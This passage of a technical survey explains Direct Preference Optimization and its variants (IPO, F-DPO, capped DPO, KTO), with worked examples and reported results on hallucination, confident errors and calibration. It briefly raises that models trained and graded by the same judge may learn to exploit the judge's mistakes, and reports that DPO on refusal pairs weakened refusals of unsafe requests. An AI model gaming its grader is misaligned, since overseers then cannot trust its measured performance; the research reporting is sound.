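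Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues avoid it by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The first term is the policy's implied reward for the answer. The second depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one answer's reward from another's. In the example, the implied reward is 0.38 for Canberra and −0.62 for Sydney. These differ by exactly 1, as the true rewards do.

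DPO puts the policy being trained, π, in place of π* and adjusts it to make the observed comparisons as probable as possible. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

L = −log σ(m), with margin m = β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]

and its gradient is

−β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)]

A training step moves against the gradient, so it pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected one down. The gradient weight σ(−m) is the probability, under the implied rewards, that the rejected answer is the better one, so pairs that the policy ranks wrongly count most. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weight could make the model degenerate.

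The table works through one pair, with "Canberra" preferred to "Sydney", the same reference model and β = 1.

| Policy's probability of Canberra / Sydney | Margin | Predicted preference for Canberra | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 / 0.40 (start of training) | 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 / 0.50 | −0.45 | 39% | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 0.60 / 0.20 | 0.88 | 71% | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 0.06 / 0.02 | 0.88 | 71% | 0.35 | 0.29 |

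A policy that gives Canberra a probability of 0.60 and one that gives it 0.06 have the same loss, because the loss depends only on how the ratio between the two answers' probabilities has changed. The loss doesn't depend on where the second policy puts the other 92% of its probability.

### Which pairs to label

DPO needs only two answers to each prompt and a judgment of which is better. Unlike R-Tuning, it doesn't need gold answers or a test of what the model knows. The answers normally come from the reference model. When Rafailov and colleagues reuse a public dataset whose answers came from another model, they first fine-tune a model on the preferred answers and use it as the reference model. Their dialogue experiment used a dataset of 170,000 conversations, each ending in two replies and a human choice between them.

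Human judgments cost far more than model samples, so it can pay to generate many answers and label only some of the pairs. Eight answers to a prompt make 28 possible pairs. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, worked out which ones to send to raters. They measure how far the trained policy falls short of the optimum on the RLHF objective, and prove that with n labelled pairs the shortfall is, with high probability, at most

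(C / n) · tr(I Σ⁺)

Here C is a constant and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. I is the Fisher information, which measures how much the policy's answers change when its parameters change. Σ measures how much the margins of the chosen pairs change with the same parameters, and Σ⁺ is its pseudo-inverse. The trace is large when little can be learned from the comparisons about parameters that strongly affect the answers, for example when the two answers in each pair are nearly the same. Han and colleagues also prove a lower bound that contains the same trace and holds for any way of learning from those labels, so a better training method could not make up for badly chosen pairs.

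The best choice of pairs to label depends on the optimal policy, which nobody knows beforehand. Han and colleagues use the reference model's parameters instead, which works well if the optimal policy is not far from the reference model. In simulations, this came close to the ideal choice. Drawing pairs in proportion to the reference model's probabilities, which concentrates labels on its most probable answers, did worse than drawing them uniformly.

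The gains also appeared in small language models. With GPT-2-large, a budget of 175 comparisons and eight candidate answers per prompt, the selected pairs gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than arbitrary pairs. With Pythia-2.8B, Han and colleagues selected 50% or 60% of 160,800 existing dialogue pairs, and models trained on these had higher win rates than models trained on an arbitrary subset of the same size. Because the second test did not use a larger pool of new answers, it shows only that some existing pairs are more useful than others.

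### What the guarantee requires

The policy with the lowest DPO loss also maximises RLHF's KL-penalised objective for some reward r* if three conditions hold. Raters must choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts from r*, the language model must be able to express the optimal policy for r*, and the data must contain enough comparisons to determine the relative reward of every relevant answer. Rafailov and colleagues also prove, "under mild assumptions", that any reward can be written as DPO's implied reward plus a term that depends only on the prompt, so the change of variables can represent any Bradley–Terry preferences.

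DPO and RLHF can share an optimal policy that is not the right one. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the two objectives have the same optimum even when raters do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, provided that some finite reward fits the comparisons best. Both methods then optimise that reward, which may describe the raters poorly.

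### Preferences that no finite reward explains

Suppose raters prefer answer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, A's reward is 1 higher than B's and B's is 1 higher than C's, so A's is 2 higher than C's and raters should prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they prefer A to C only 73% of the time, no set of rewards fits all three results, even though the raters rank the answers consistently.

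Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure this misfit by adding up the log-odds around each triangle of answers. Here the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A sum to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, whereas Bradley–Terry requires zero. The average squared sum over random triples, which they call triangle-curl, is zero exactly when some reward explains the preferences. Their upper bound on DPO's excess loss has one term for the limits of the network and another for triangle-curl. A larger network can shrink the first term towards zero but doesn't change the second. Cycles are the extreme case of this misfit and can arise when a dataset pools raters who disagree.

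Unanimous preferences cause a different problem. If raters always prefer y to y′, Bradley–Terry can match them only with an infinite difference in reward. The optimal policy then gives y′ zero probability for every value of β, so the KL penalty has no effect. Preferences in real data easily look unanimous, because most datasets have only one label per pair. Even with three raters, a true preference of 80% produces three identical votes more than half the time.

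Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect with three answers, comparing each pair once. One answer beat both others, and DPO learned to always give that answer, however large they made β. They argue that the effect is weaker in RLHF because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. DPO trains no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), gives the margin a finite target. Let h be the margin divided by β, that is, the difference between the two log-probability ratios. The IPO loss is

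(h − 1 / (2β))²

With β = 1, the target for h is 0.5. The policy that gives Canberra 0.60 and Sydney 0.20 has h = 0.88, so IPO would move it back towards the reference model, while DPO would move it further away. If there are only two answers, the reference model gives each 50%, and raters always prefer the first, IPO gives the first answer 62% with β = 1 and 99% with β = 0.1. DPO gives it 100% in both cases. The experiments in the IPO paper cover only such small examples. Even with a finite target for the margin, the probability of each answer can still fall.

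### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

DPO often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls even though the loss is falling. Displacement is harmless if the probability moves to equally good answers, such as "yes" instead of "Yes", but they call it catastrophic if the probability moves to much worse ones.

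They produced both kinds by training on a single prompt with one-word answers. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, and the probability shifted to other spellings of "yes". When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and that of forms of "Yes" rose sharply. IPO gave similar results.

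The cause lies in how the model represents words. Each token has an output vector, and its score depends on how well that vector lines up with the model's internal state. Training on a pair pushes the state along the difference between the preferred and the rejected vectors. If the two words are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remaining direction may line up better with some third word than with the preferred one. For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the model's internal states, called CHES:

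CHES = ⟨s_w, s_l⟩ − ‖s_w‖²

where s_w and s_l are the sums of the hidden states over the preferred and the rejected answer. In tests on subsets of 512 pairs, a higher score went with a larger fall in the probability of the preferred answers. The number of edits separating the two texts did not predict the fall.

In a more practical experiment, Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach two models to refuse unsafe requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The models had written both answers in each pair, and for more than 70% of the prompts both were refusals. Training the models to prefer one refusal over another moved probability away from refusing. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate. Adding an SFT term also prevented the drop but raised the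 refusal rate less. Pairs that rank one wording of "I don't know" above another might weaken abstention in the same way, though Razin and colleagues tested only unsafe requests.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the likelihoods of both preferred and rejected answers also dropped sharply on held-out prompts. Wills and colleagues use the loss to bound how often the policy raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, compared with the reference model. This share is at most √(2e) below the best achievable, where e is the excess loss, so an excess loss of 0.005 means a shortfall of at most ten percentage points. The bound does not show which answer the model will give. If the reference model gives Sydney 0.8 and Canberra 0.1, and training moves them to 0.7 and 0.2, the policy has shifted towards the preferred answer, Canberra, but still usually answers Sydney.

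A fall in the preferred answer's probability can also be a good sign. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with three answers, in which the second answer's features lie halfway between those of the first and the third. Suppose that each answer starts with a probability of one third and the data contain only comparisons in which the second beats the first. DPO shifts the model towards the features that distinguish the second answer from the first, and the third has even more of them. One such shift gives probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The preferred answer has become less likely, but the model has generalised correctly if the third answer is the best.

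### Answers missing from the data

Whether such extrapolation succeeds depends on what the comparisons cover. Song and colleagues define global coverage as an upper limit C on the ratio π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) for every answer and every policy that training might produce. This condition holds, for example, if the reference model gives every answer a probability of at least 1/C. They assume the data come from the reference model, so raters have judged no answer that it never gives.

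Their counterexample has a reference model that gives only two of three possible answers. Suppose each of the two has probability 0.5 and a true reward of 0, and β = 1. A policy whose implied rewards are both −0.1 is nearly right on all the data, but it gives each of those answers a probability of 0.5 × e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.45, so almost 10% of the probability goes to the third answer. Because the reference model never gives that answer, the KL divergence is infinite and the policy's value on the RLHF objective is minus infinity. IPO has the same weakness.

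The infinity arises only because of the zero, and real language models give every text some tiny probability. Even so, a policy can raise such an answer's probability by an enormous factor without being penalised by any comparison in the data. Song and colleagues add that the usual claim that DPO is equivalent to RLHF holds only if the implied rewards are exact for every possible answer. Supervised training can guarantee only a small average error on answers like those in the data.

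With global coverage, DPO's shortfall from the optimum is at most proportional to C√ε, where ε is the average squared error of its implied reward. In online RLHF, if the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R/β, so only policies within that limit need coverage. RLHF needs less coverage because it measures the divergence on fresh samples from the current policy, whereas DPO doesn't sample from its policy during training.

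Song and colleagues therefore combined the DPO loss with a KL penalty on newly generated samples, which need no human labels. When they trained Pythia-2.8B to summarise Reddit posts, the win rate rose from 44.4% with plain DPO to 50.5%, and the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. However, generating the samples uses some of the computation that DPO saves.

### Models that cannot express the optimum

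The derivation also assumes that the policy can adjust the probability of every answer to every prompt separately. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so raising one answer's probability changes others. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show that with such a model, DPO finds the expressible implied reward whose predicted choices are closest to the raters', weighting each pair by the number of times it appears in the data. The weights don't matter if the model can express the true reward, but otherwise the result depends on which pairs appear most often.

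Their example has three answers with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a model whose single parameter θ gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Raising the probability of the first answer therefore always lowers that of the second, which has the highest reward. Training starts at θ = 0, where all three answers are equally likely and the average reward is 2.

Now suppose almost all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third. Raters prefer the first 73% of the time, and DPO matches this by setting θ = 1/β. With β = 10, the probabilities become 0.37, 0.30 and 0.33, and the average reward falls to 1.97, below its value before training. The model now gives the second-best answer most often. RLHF would move θ the other way, because it optimises the average reward of the policy's own answers.

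The fall is small because a large β keeps the policy near its starting point, where the analysis by Gopalan and colleagues applies. But the failure occurs even with unlimited, noise-free Bradley–Terry data and a reference model that gives every answer equal probability, so more labels of the same kind or better coverage by the reference model would not prevent it. Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds auxiliary variables to the loss to account for the part of the reward the model cannot represent. They report that AuxDPO matches held-out human preferences better than DPO.

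### DPO and RLHF under the same assumptions

Comparing the guarantees of the two methods is difficult because researchers have usually analysed them with different targets. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) puts similar methods in one framework. It assumes that an ideal language model π* exists and that raters prefer answer a to answer b with probability

π*(a|x)^γ / (π*(a|x)^γ + π*(b|x)^γ)

where γ sets how sharply they distinguish between answers. This is a Bradley–Terry model whose reward is γ log π*. The goal is to recover π* itself, rather than to maximise a reward.

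The DPO-like estimator fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without the reference model's probabilities in the loss. The RLHF-like estimator first fits a reward model, then trains the policy on its own samples with an additional term that rewards variety. Both are consistent, meaning that they converge to π* as the number of comparisons n grows. Leaving out constants and the allowed failure probability, the bounds on the KL divergence between π* and the trained policy are:

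- DPO-like: (C_Π / γ²) · ln|Π| / n
- RLHF-like: ln|Π| / n + (C_R / γ²) · ln|R| / n

Π is the set of policies the model can express, R is the set of reward models, and the logarithm of each set's size measures its complexity, or how much there is to learn. C_Π and C_R measure how poorly the data cover the answers that matter. Poor coverage multiplies the complexity of the policy set in the DPO-like bound, but only that of the reward model set in the RLHF-like bound. With invented values of ln|Π| = 1,000, ln|R| = 10, C_Π = C_R = 50 and γ = 1, the DPO-like bound is 50,000/n and the RLHF-like bound is 1,500/n.

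The advantage therefore depends on reward models being much simpler to learn than policies. *Beyond RLHF* assumes they are, because judging an answer is often easier than writing one. The proofs also require that the model can express π* exactly. Both results are upper bounds, so the RLHF-like method has the better guarantee, but the DPO-like method does not necessarily do worse.

Experiments conflict on whether DPO or RLHF performs better. On summaries of Reddit posts, Rafailov and colleagues reported a 61% win rate against human-written summaries for DPO and 57% for RLHF with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. On the same task, *Beyond RLHF* reports 55.6% for DPO and 82.0% for RLHF with Pythia-6.9B, and 47.3% for DPO and 72.0% for RLHF with Pythia-2.8B. The base models and training set-ups differed, so the earlier result may partly reflect a weak PPO baseline. The later result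 agrees with the coverage theory.

### Preference and truth

All these results measure success by the raters' preferences. The reward r* is whatever explains their choices, and it may have nothing to do with accuracy. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a confident sentence naming Sydney as Australia's capital to a bare "Canberra", as Chaduvula and colleagues warned could happen. Under Bradley–Terry, the Sydney answer has a reward 0.85 higher. If the reference model gives Canberra 0.5 and Sydney 0.4, the optimal policy with β = 1 multiplies the ratio of Sydney to Canberra by 7/3, from 0.8 to 1.9. With β = 0.1, it multiplies the ratio by (7/3)^10, or about 4,800.

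Every condition of the guarantee can hold in this example. More comparisons, wider coverage and a more flexible model would bring the trained policy closer to answering "Sydney". DPO makes true answers more likely only to the extent that raters recognised and preferred them.

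## What preference training does when the preferred answer is false

Two studies from 2026 tested how preference training affects false answers. One corrected pairs whose preferred answer was false, then counted the trained models' false answers. The other counted the false answers that models gave with near-certainty. The first study's remedy pushes true and false answers further apart than DPO does, whereas the second's limits how far training can push the two answers in any pair apart.

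### Correcting the pairs: F-DPO

Chaduvula and colleagues started from Skywork, a dataset of about 80,000 answer pairs ranked by people and judge models. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled every answer as factual or hallucinated. A language model also inserted two or three subtle errors into correct answers while keeping them fluent and confident. The final set has 45,000 pairs: 20,000 with one factual and one hallucinated answer, 15,000 with two factual answers, and 10,000 with two hallucinated answers.

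F-DPO (factuality-aware DPO) makes two changes. First, it flips every pair in which the preferred answer is labelled hallucinated and the rejected one factual, so "Sydney over Canberra" becomes "Canberra over Sydney". Pairs whose answers have the same label keep their order.

The second change is to the loss. Let h be the difference between the two answers' log-probability ratios, as in the IPO loss. Let Δ be 1 if the preferred answer is factual and the rejected one hallucinated, and 0 if the labels are equal. The F-DPO loss is

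−log σ(β(h − λΔ))

The main experiments use λ = 100. DPO puts less weight on a pair as the policy learns to rank it correctly, whereas F-DPO keeps the weight on a true/false pair high until h approaches λ. Chaduvula and colleagues do not state β. If it is 0.1, a common value, the gradient weight on such a pair starts at almost 1, compared with 0.5 under DPO, and is still 0.5 when h reaches 100. The weight cannot exceed 1, so a larger λ mostly keeps it high for longer. This fits their finding that λ = 20 already did much better than DPO and that values above 100 added little.

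They trained seven instruction-tuned models and had GPT-4o-mini score the answers. Answers that scored below 5 out of 10 counted as hallucinations. The table gives the percentage of these on held-out Skywork prompts and on AlpacaEval.

| Model | Skywork: before | DPO | F-DPO | AlpacaEval: before | DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
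| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 8.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 15.4 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 11.0 | 15.0 | 9.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 4.5 |

On the Skywork prompts, ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five models and lowered it in two. The rates are all multiples of 0.2%, which is consistent with a test set of 500 prompts. If so, the rise for Qwen2.5-14B amounts to four answers, and only three of the seven changes exceed two standard errors: the rises for Qwen2-7B and Gemma-2-2B, and the fall for Qwen3-8B.

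Chaduvula and colleagues also flipped the pairs for five of the models but kept the ordinary DPO loss, which gives better evidence that false preferred answers did the harm. All five had lower rates than after DPO on the original pairs. Qwen2-7B's rate, for example, was 17.6% instead of 23.8%. DPO on the original pairs had made four of the five models worse. With flipped pairs, three of those four ended below their starting rates, and the fourth, LLaMA-3-8B, ended 0.2 points above.

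F-DPO lowered the rate in six of the seven models, with the largest fall in Qwen3-8B, from 42.4% to 8.4%. The exception was Gemma-2-2B, whose rate was lower after F-DPO than after DPO but higher than before either. For Gemma-2-9B, flipping alone gave a slightly lower rate (6.4%) than the full method.

The margin term also helped without flipping, even though the false preferred answers were still in the data. The formula suggests why. For a misordered pair, Δ is −1, so the loss is −log σ(β(h + 100)), which is close to zero from the start, and the pair has almost no effect on training. The margin term therefore effectively removes misordered pairs, as well as strengthening the training signal from correctly ordered ones. For Qwen3-8B, it cut the rate to 15.0% by itself, compared with 28.0% for flipping alone.

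The evidence is less clear on whether to remove pairs in which both answers are false. Removing them raised the hallucination rate in three of five models and lowered it in the other two, but the average factuality score rose in four of the five.

### The judge that labels and grades

GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training answers and graded the results, so F-DPO may have taught the models to satisfy this judge, even where it is wrong. Under the strict labelling prompt, an answer counts as hallucinated if it is vague, incomplete or unverifiable, even if it contains no false statement, while the grading prompt tells the judge not to be harsh. Chaduvula and colleagues report a correlation of 0.8 between the judge's assessments and human annotations on a sample of outputs. This suggests the judge is generally reliable, but it doesn't rule out mistakes that the models learned to exploit during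 training.

The factuality score can also depend on whether the model refuses a harmful request. One test prompt was a request for help with a guide to bypassing an agency's encryption. The DPO model complied and scored 1 for factuality because the judge objected to the illegal request, while the F-DPO model declined and scored 9. Some of the measured fall in hallucinations may therefore come from refusing harmful requests.

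TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, provides a check that doesn't rely on this judge. Its multiple-choice version measures how often the model gives the true option the highest probability. Qwen2.5-14B did so on 50.0% of 500 questions before training, 47.2% after DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. These results agree with the judge's, though for only one model.

Helpfulness, which GPT-4o-mini also scored from 0 to 10, rose in all seven models on the Skywork prompts. On AlpacaEval it stayed level or rose slightly in six models but fell from 8.21 to 8.00 in Qwen3-8B, whose share of inadequate answers rose from 4% to 6%. Chaduvula and colleagues describe this drop as a local trade-off, in which strong training for factuality suppresses well-written but uncertain answers.

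However, on AlpacaEval the same model lost some helpfulness and also hallucinated more after F-DPO, on about 24 of the 805 prompts instead of 14. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had judged 49% of the model's Skywork answers inadequate, but only 4% of its AlpacaEval answers. A gap that large suggests that the Skywork answers had some problem other than missing knowledge, which makes the five-fold fall in hallucinations hard to interpret.

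### An error that a program can recognise

The label is more reliable when software can detect the error exactly. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the technical report on an open model, describes a test of DPO to reduce "tool hallucination", where the model tries to call a tool, such as a search engine or a Python interpreter, when the prompt offers none. Tool hallucination is an invalid action rather than a false statement, so its rate isn't comparable with the others here.

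The model wrote 32 solutions to each of 2,000 mathematics and science problems, which gave about 50,000 preference pairs. Some pairs ranked solutions by whether the final answer was correct. Others penalised any tool call made when no tools were available. After 50 training steps, such calls fell from 8.33% to 0.7% of answers on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 1.25% to zero on AIME25, a mathematics competition. Accuracy rose by about four points on both.

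NVIDIA left DPO out of the released model because reinforcement learning had done about as well. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) builds similar pairs, in which the preferred answer is an honest abstention if the required tool is missing and correct tool use if it is available. In both cases the prompt contains the information the model needs to avoid the error, whereas a question about an obscure person does not.

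### Errors made with near-certainty

A false answer does more damage when the model gives it a high probability, because many systems withhold only low-probability answers. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five pretrained base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 short questions. Of these, 12,509 came from PopQA, which covers Wikidata facts about famous and obscure subjects, and the rest came from TriviaQA.

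Confidence here is the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's tokens. An answer with three tokens of probability 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90 has a confidence of 0.96. A confident error is a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 0.95. Two annotators checked 500 confident errors and confirmed that 493 were false.

| Model | Accuracy: base / instruct | Confident errors: base / instruct | Share of confident answers that were right: base / instruct |
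|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% / 41.6% | 97 / 1,366 | 96% / 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% / 37.9% | 50 / 1,768 | 97% / 74% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.3% / 45.6% | 38 / 596 | 97% / 89% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% / 47.6% | 56 / 560 | 97% / 89% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% / 43.4% | 104 / 2,061 | 96% / 77% |

Confident errors were 10 to 35 times as common in the instruct models as in the base models. The instruct models also gave two to four times as many confident right answers, so part of the rise comes from greater confidence in general. But their confident answers were also less reliable. If a system released only answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, about one in 25 or fewer would be wrong with a base model, and up to one in four with an instruct model (last column, calculated from the study's counts).

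Raising the threshold recovers little of this. When Huang and colleagues discarded the least confident fifth of these answers, accuracy on the rest rose from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral-7B and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen3-8B. Sampling again doesn't expose most of the errors either. Mistral-7B repeated 68% of its confident errors in ten samples at a moderate temperature. R-Tuning-U measures certainty by agreement between samples, so it would tend to label such answers "I am sure".

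### Two sets of counts, and the part played by the chat format

Instruct models normally receive questions in a chat format, which might itself raise their confidence. Huang and colleagues therefore retested three instruct models with a plain "Q:" and "A:" prompt. Confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 for Mistral-7B, from 924 to 378 for Qwen3-8B and from 637 to 108 for LLaMA-3-8B. The corresponding base models made 63, 92 and 18 confident errors, respectively.

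Removing the chat format eliminated 49% of the added errors for Mistral-7B, 66% for Qwen3-8B and 85% for LLaMA-3-8B. These figures do not support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that changes to the model's weights account for most of the rise. The comparison is also imperfect, because the base models' prompt included two worked examples that the plain prompt lacked. Without the chat format, the instruct models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a related effect of the format, that tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer supplied by the user.

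The counts in this prompt test differ from those in the main comparison. One mismatch is explained by the use of different models, LLaMA-3-8B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, but the counts also differ for Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, which appear in both. Qwen3-8B's count rises 35-fold in the main comparison (50 to 1,768) and 10-fold in the prompt test (92 to 924), on the same number of questions.

The second set of counts agrees with a breakdown by dataset in the study's appendix, where accuracy rises after instruction tuning instead of falling. With the two datasets combined, Mistral-7B's accuracy goes from about 36% for the base model to 48% for the instruct model, rather than from 52.3% to 41.6%. Huang and colleagues do not explain the difference. Both sets show at least ten times as many confident errors in the instruct models when they use the chat format, so that result is fairly secure, but the exact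 multiples and the claim that instruction tuning made the models less accurate are not.

### How much of the rise comes from DPO

Comparing a base model with an instruct model measures the combined effect of everything the developer did in between, which can include SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning. The study doesn't report which of these produced the five instruct models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of DPO.

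Models with a published checkpoint after each training stage are more informative. Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe, trains LLaMA-3.1-8B with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. Confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after SFT, 621 after DPO and 852 after RLVR. All four checkpoints gave answers about three tokens long, so length doesn't distort the comparison.

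During the DPO stage, confident wrong answers rose from 1.2% to 2.8% of all questions and confident right ones from 13.3% to 21.3%. About one in six of the added confident answers was wrong, compared with one in nine during SFT and one in four during RLVR. DPO contributed to the problem, but the problem began before DPO and was worse during RLVR by this measure.

In a second series, based on an older Mistral-7B, the base model made 186 confident errors, the SFT model 13 and the DPO model 655. The low SFT count makes DPO's effect look much larger than in the first series, but it is low because the SFT model answered in sentences of about ten tokens, where ordinary choices between words such as "the" and "is" pull the average probability below the 0.95 threshold. With a threshold of 0.80, the SFT model made slightly more confident errors than the base model (1,473 against 1,341).

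Training one model in two ways on the same answers better isolates the effect of the loss function. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by SFT and by DPO, using the SFT targets as DPO's preferred answers. SFT produced well-calibrated confidence (the model's probabilities matched how often it was right), while DPO made calibration worse. The preferred answers were correct, so mislabelled preferences can't be the cause. On TriviaQA, though, the rejected answer was an empty string, so the preference pairs only trained the model to favour any answer over no answer.

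DPO can also make a model worse at noticing its mistakes. In *Forward versus Backward* (2026), a model checking its own work flagged 67.8% of its errors before DPO and about 45% afterwards, even though its accuracy had improved.

### Capping the margin

DPO's loss rewards a larger margin however large the margin already is. Huang and colleagues argue that this drives models towards certainty, and their remedy is a ceiling. If m is the DPO margin, their loss is

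−log σ(min(m, M)), with M = M₀ · exp(−γH / ln V)

Here H is the entropy of the reference model's prediction for the first token of the answer, and V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary, so H / ln V runs from 0 (one token is certain) to 1 (every token is equally likely). With the paper's settings of M₀ = 3.8 and γ = 1, the ceiling falls from 3.8 to 1.4 over that range. Once a pair's margin passes the ceiling, the loss is constant, so the pair contributes no gradient. IPO would instead pull the margin back towards its target.

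The adjustment for uncertainty is small in practice. The trained Mistral-7B instruct model had an average first-token entropy of about 0.9, which lowers the ceiling only from 3.8 to about 3.5. In a smaller test on 2,000 questions, the model made 153 confident errors after ordinary DPO, 142 with a fixed ceiling and 138 with the best adjustable ceiling.

The main test trained that model on 3,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, for up to ten passes through the data.

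| Passes | DPO: accuracy | DPO: confident errors | Capped: accuracy | Capped: confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 1,615 | 47.8% | 1,615 |
| 1 | 47.6% | 1,630 | 47.6% | 1,591 |
| 3 | 46.8% | 1,890 | 47.5% | 1,612 |
| 8 | 43.8% | 2,409 | 47.6% | 1,559 |
| 10 | 42.9% | 2,137 | 47.6% | 1,480 |

The headline reduction of 35.3% comes from the eighth pass, when ordinary DPO was at its worst. After one pass, the reduction was 2.4%. The cap mostly prevented DPO from adding confident errors. Even after ten passes, it had removed only 8% of the 1,615 confident errors that the instruct model already made.

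Other tests gave similar but smaller effects. After one pass on a different preference dataset, the capped model made 5% fewer confident errors than the DPO model. After two passes, the Tülu 3 SFT model made 94 confident errors with the cap and 132 without it. Qwen3-8B, however, made about 3% more confident errors with the cap.

The accompanying theorem is weaker evidence than the experiments. It proves that DPO's gradient always favours a larger margin on a training pair. Huang and colleagues infer from this that the model's first-token prediction becomes certain, but that inference can fail because likelihood displacement can make both answers less likely while the margin grows. The theorem also doesn't cover questions outside the training set. The link between margins and confidence on new questions therefore rests on their measurements, in which the gap between the scores of the two most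 likely first tokens grew from 3.61 to 4.51 over ten passes of DPO, but stayed below 3.8 with the cap.

### Pushing margins up or holding them down

F-DPO and the capped loss treat a pair in opposite ways when the model already ranks it correctly. The table gives the gradient weight on a true/false pair, assuming β = 0.1, λ = 100 and a reference model that is certain of its answer.

| Difference in log-probability ratios, h | DPO | F-DPO | Capped DPO |
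|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0 |

At h = 40, the capped loss no longer trains the model on the pair, while F-DPO still trains on it at full strength. Over three passes through its data, F-DPO apparently did not cause the degeneration that Rafailov and colleagues saw when they removed DPO's declining weight.

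The studies measured different things, so their results do not contradict each other. Chaduvula and colleagues counted low-scoring answers and did not report the probabilities the models assigned to them. Huang and colleagues trained on ordinary preferences without truth labels. Suppose a model gives 40 wrong answers in 100, two of them with near-certainty, and after training gives 10 wrong answers, five of them with near-certainty. This would be a large improvement by the first study's measure and a deterioration by the second's. Whether F-DPO has this effect is unknown, but the calibration loss in *Know When You're Wrong* suggests that correct preferences alone do not prevent it.

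A cap does not replace truth labels either. With β = 0.1, a margin capped at 3.8 still lets the ratio between two answers' probabilities grow by a factor of e³⁸, more than enough to make "Sydney" the usual answer if raters preferred it. Neither study combined the two methods, but it could be done by flipping misordered pairs, giving true/false pairs full weight at first, and dropping each one when its margin reaches the cap.

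Even that combination would not teach a model to decline to answer. When Mistral-7B was confidently wrong, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 6 among its predictions on TriviaQA, but 42 on PopQA, which has more obscure subjects. For many of the PopQA questions, "I don't know" would be a better preferred answer than a fact the model barely represents. But F-DPO could label such an answer a hallucination, because its strict labelling prompt counts missing critical facts as hallucination. If so, the abstention would carry the same label as a false answer, and F-DPO would keep whichever of the two the original raters preferred.

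## Unpaired good-or-bad labels: Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

DPO and F-DPO train on pairs of answers, but Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains on single answers rated good or bad. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed this loss in *KTO* and named it after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge uncertain gains and losses.

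### Gains, losses and a reference point

In prospect theory, people judge an outcome z by comparing it with a reference point z₀, such as what they already have. The value function gives the subjective worth of the outcome:

- v(z) = (z − z₀)^α for a gain (z ≥ z₀)
- v(z) = −λ(z₀ − z)^α for a loss (z < z₀)

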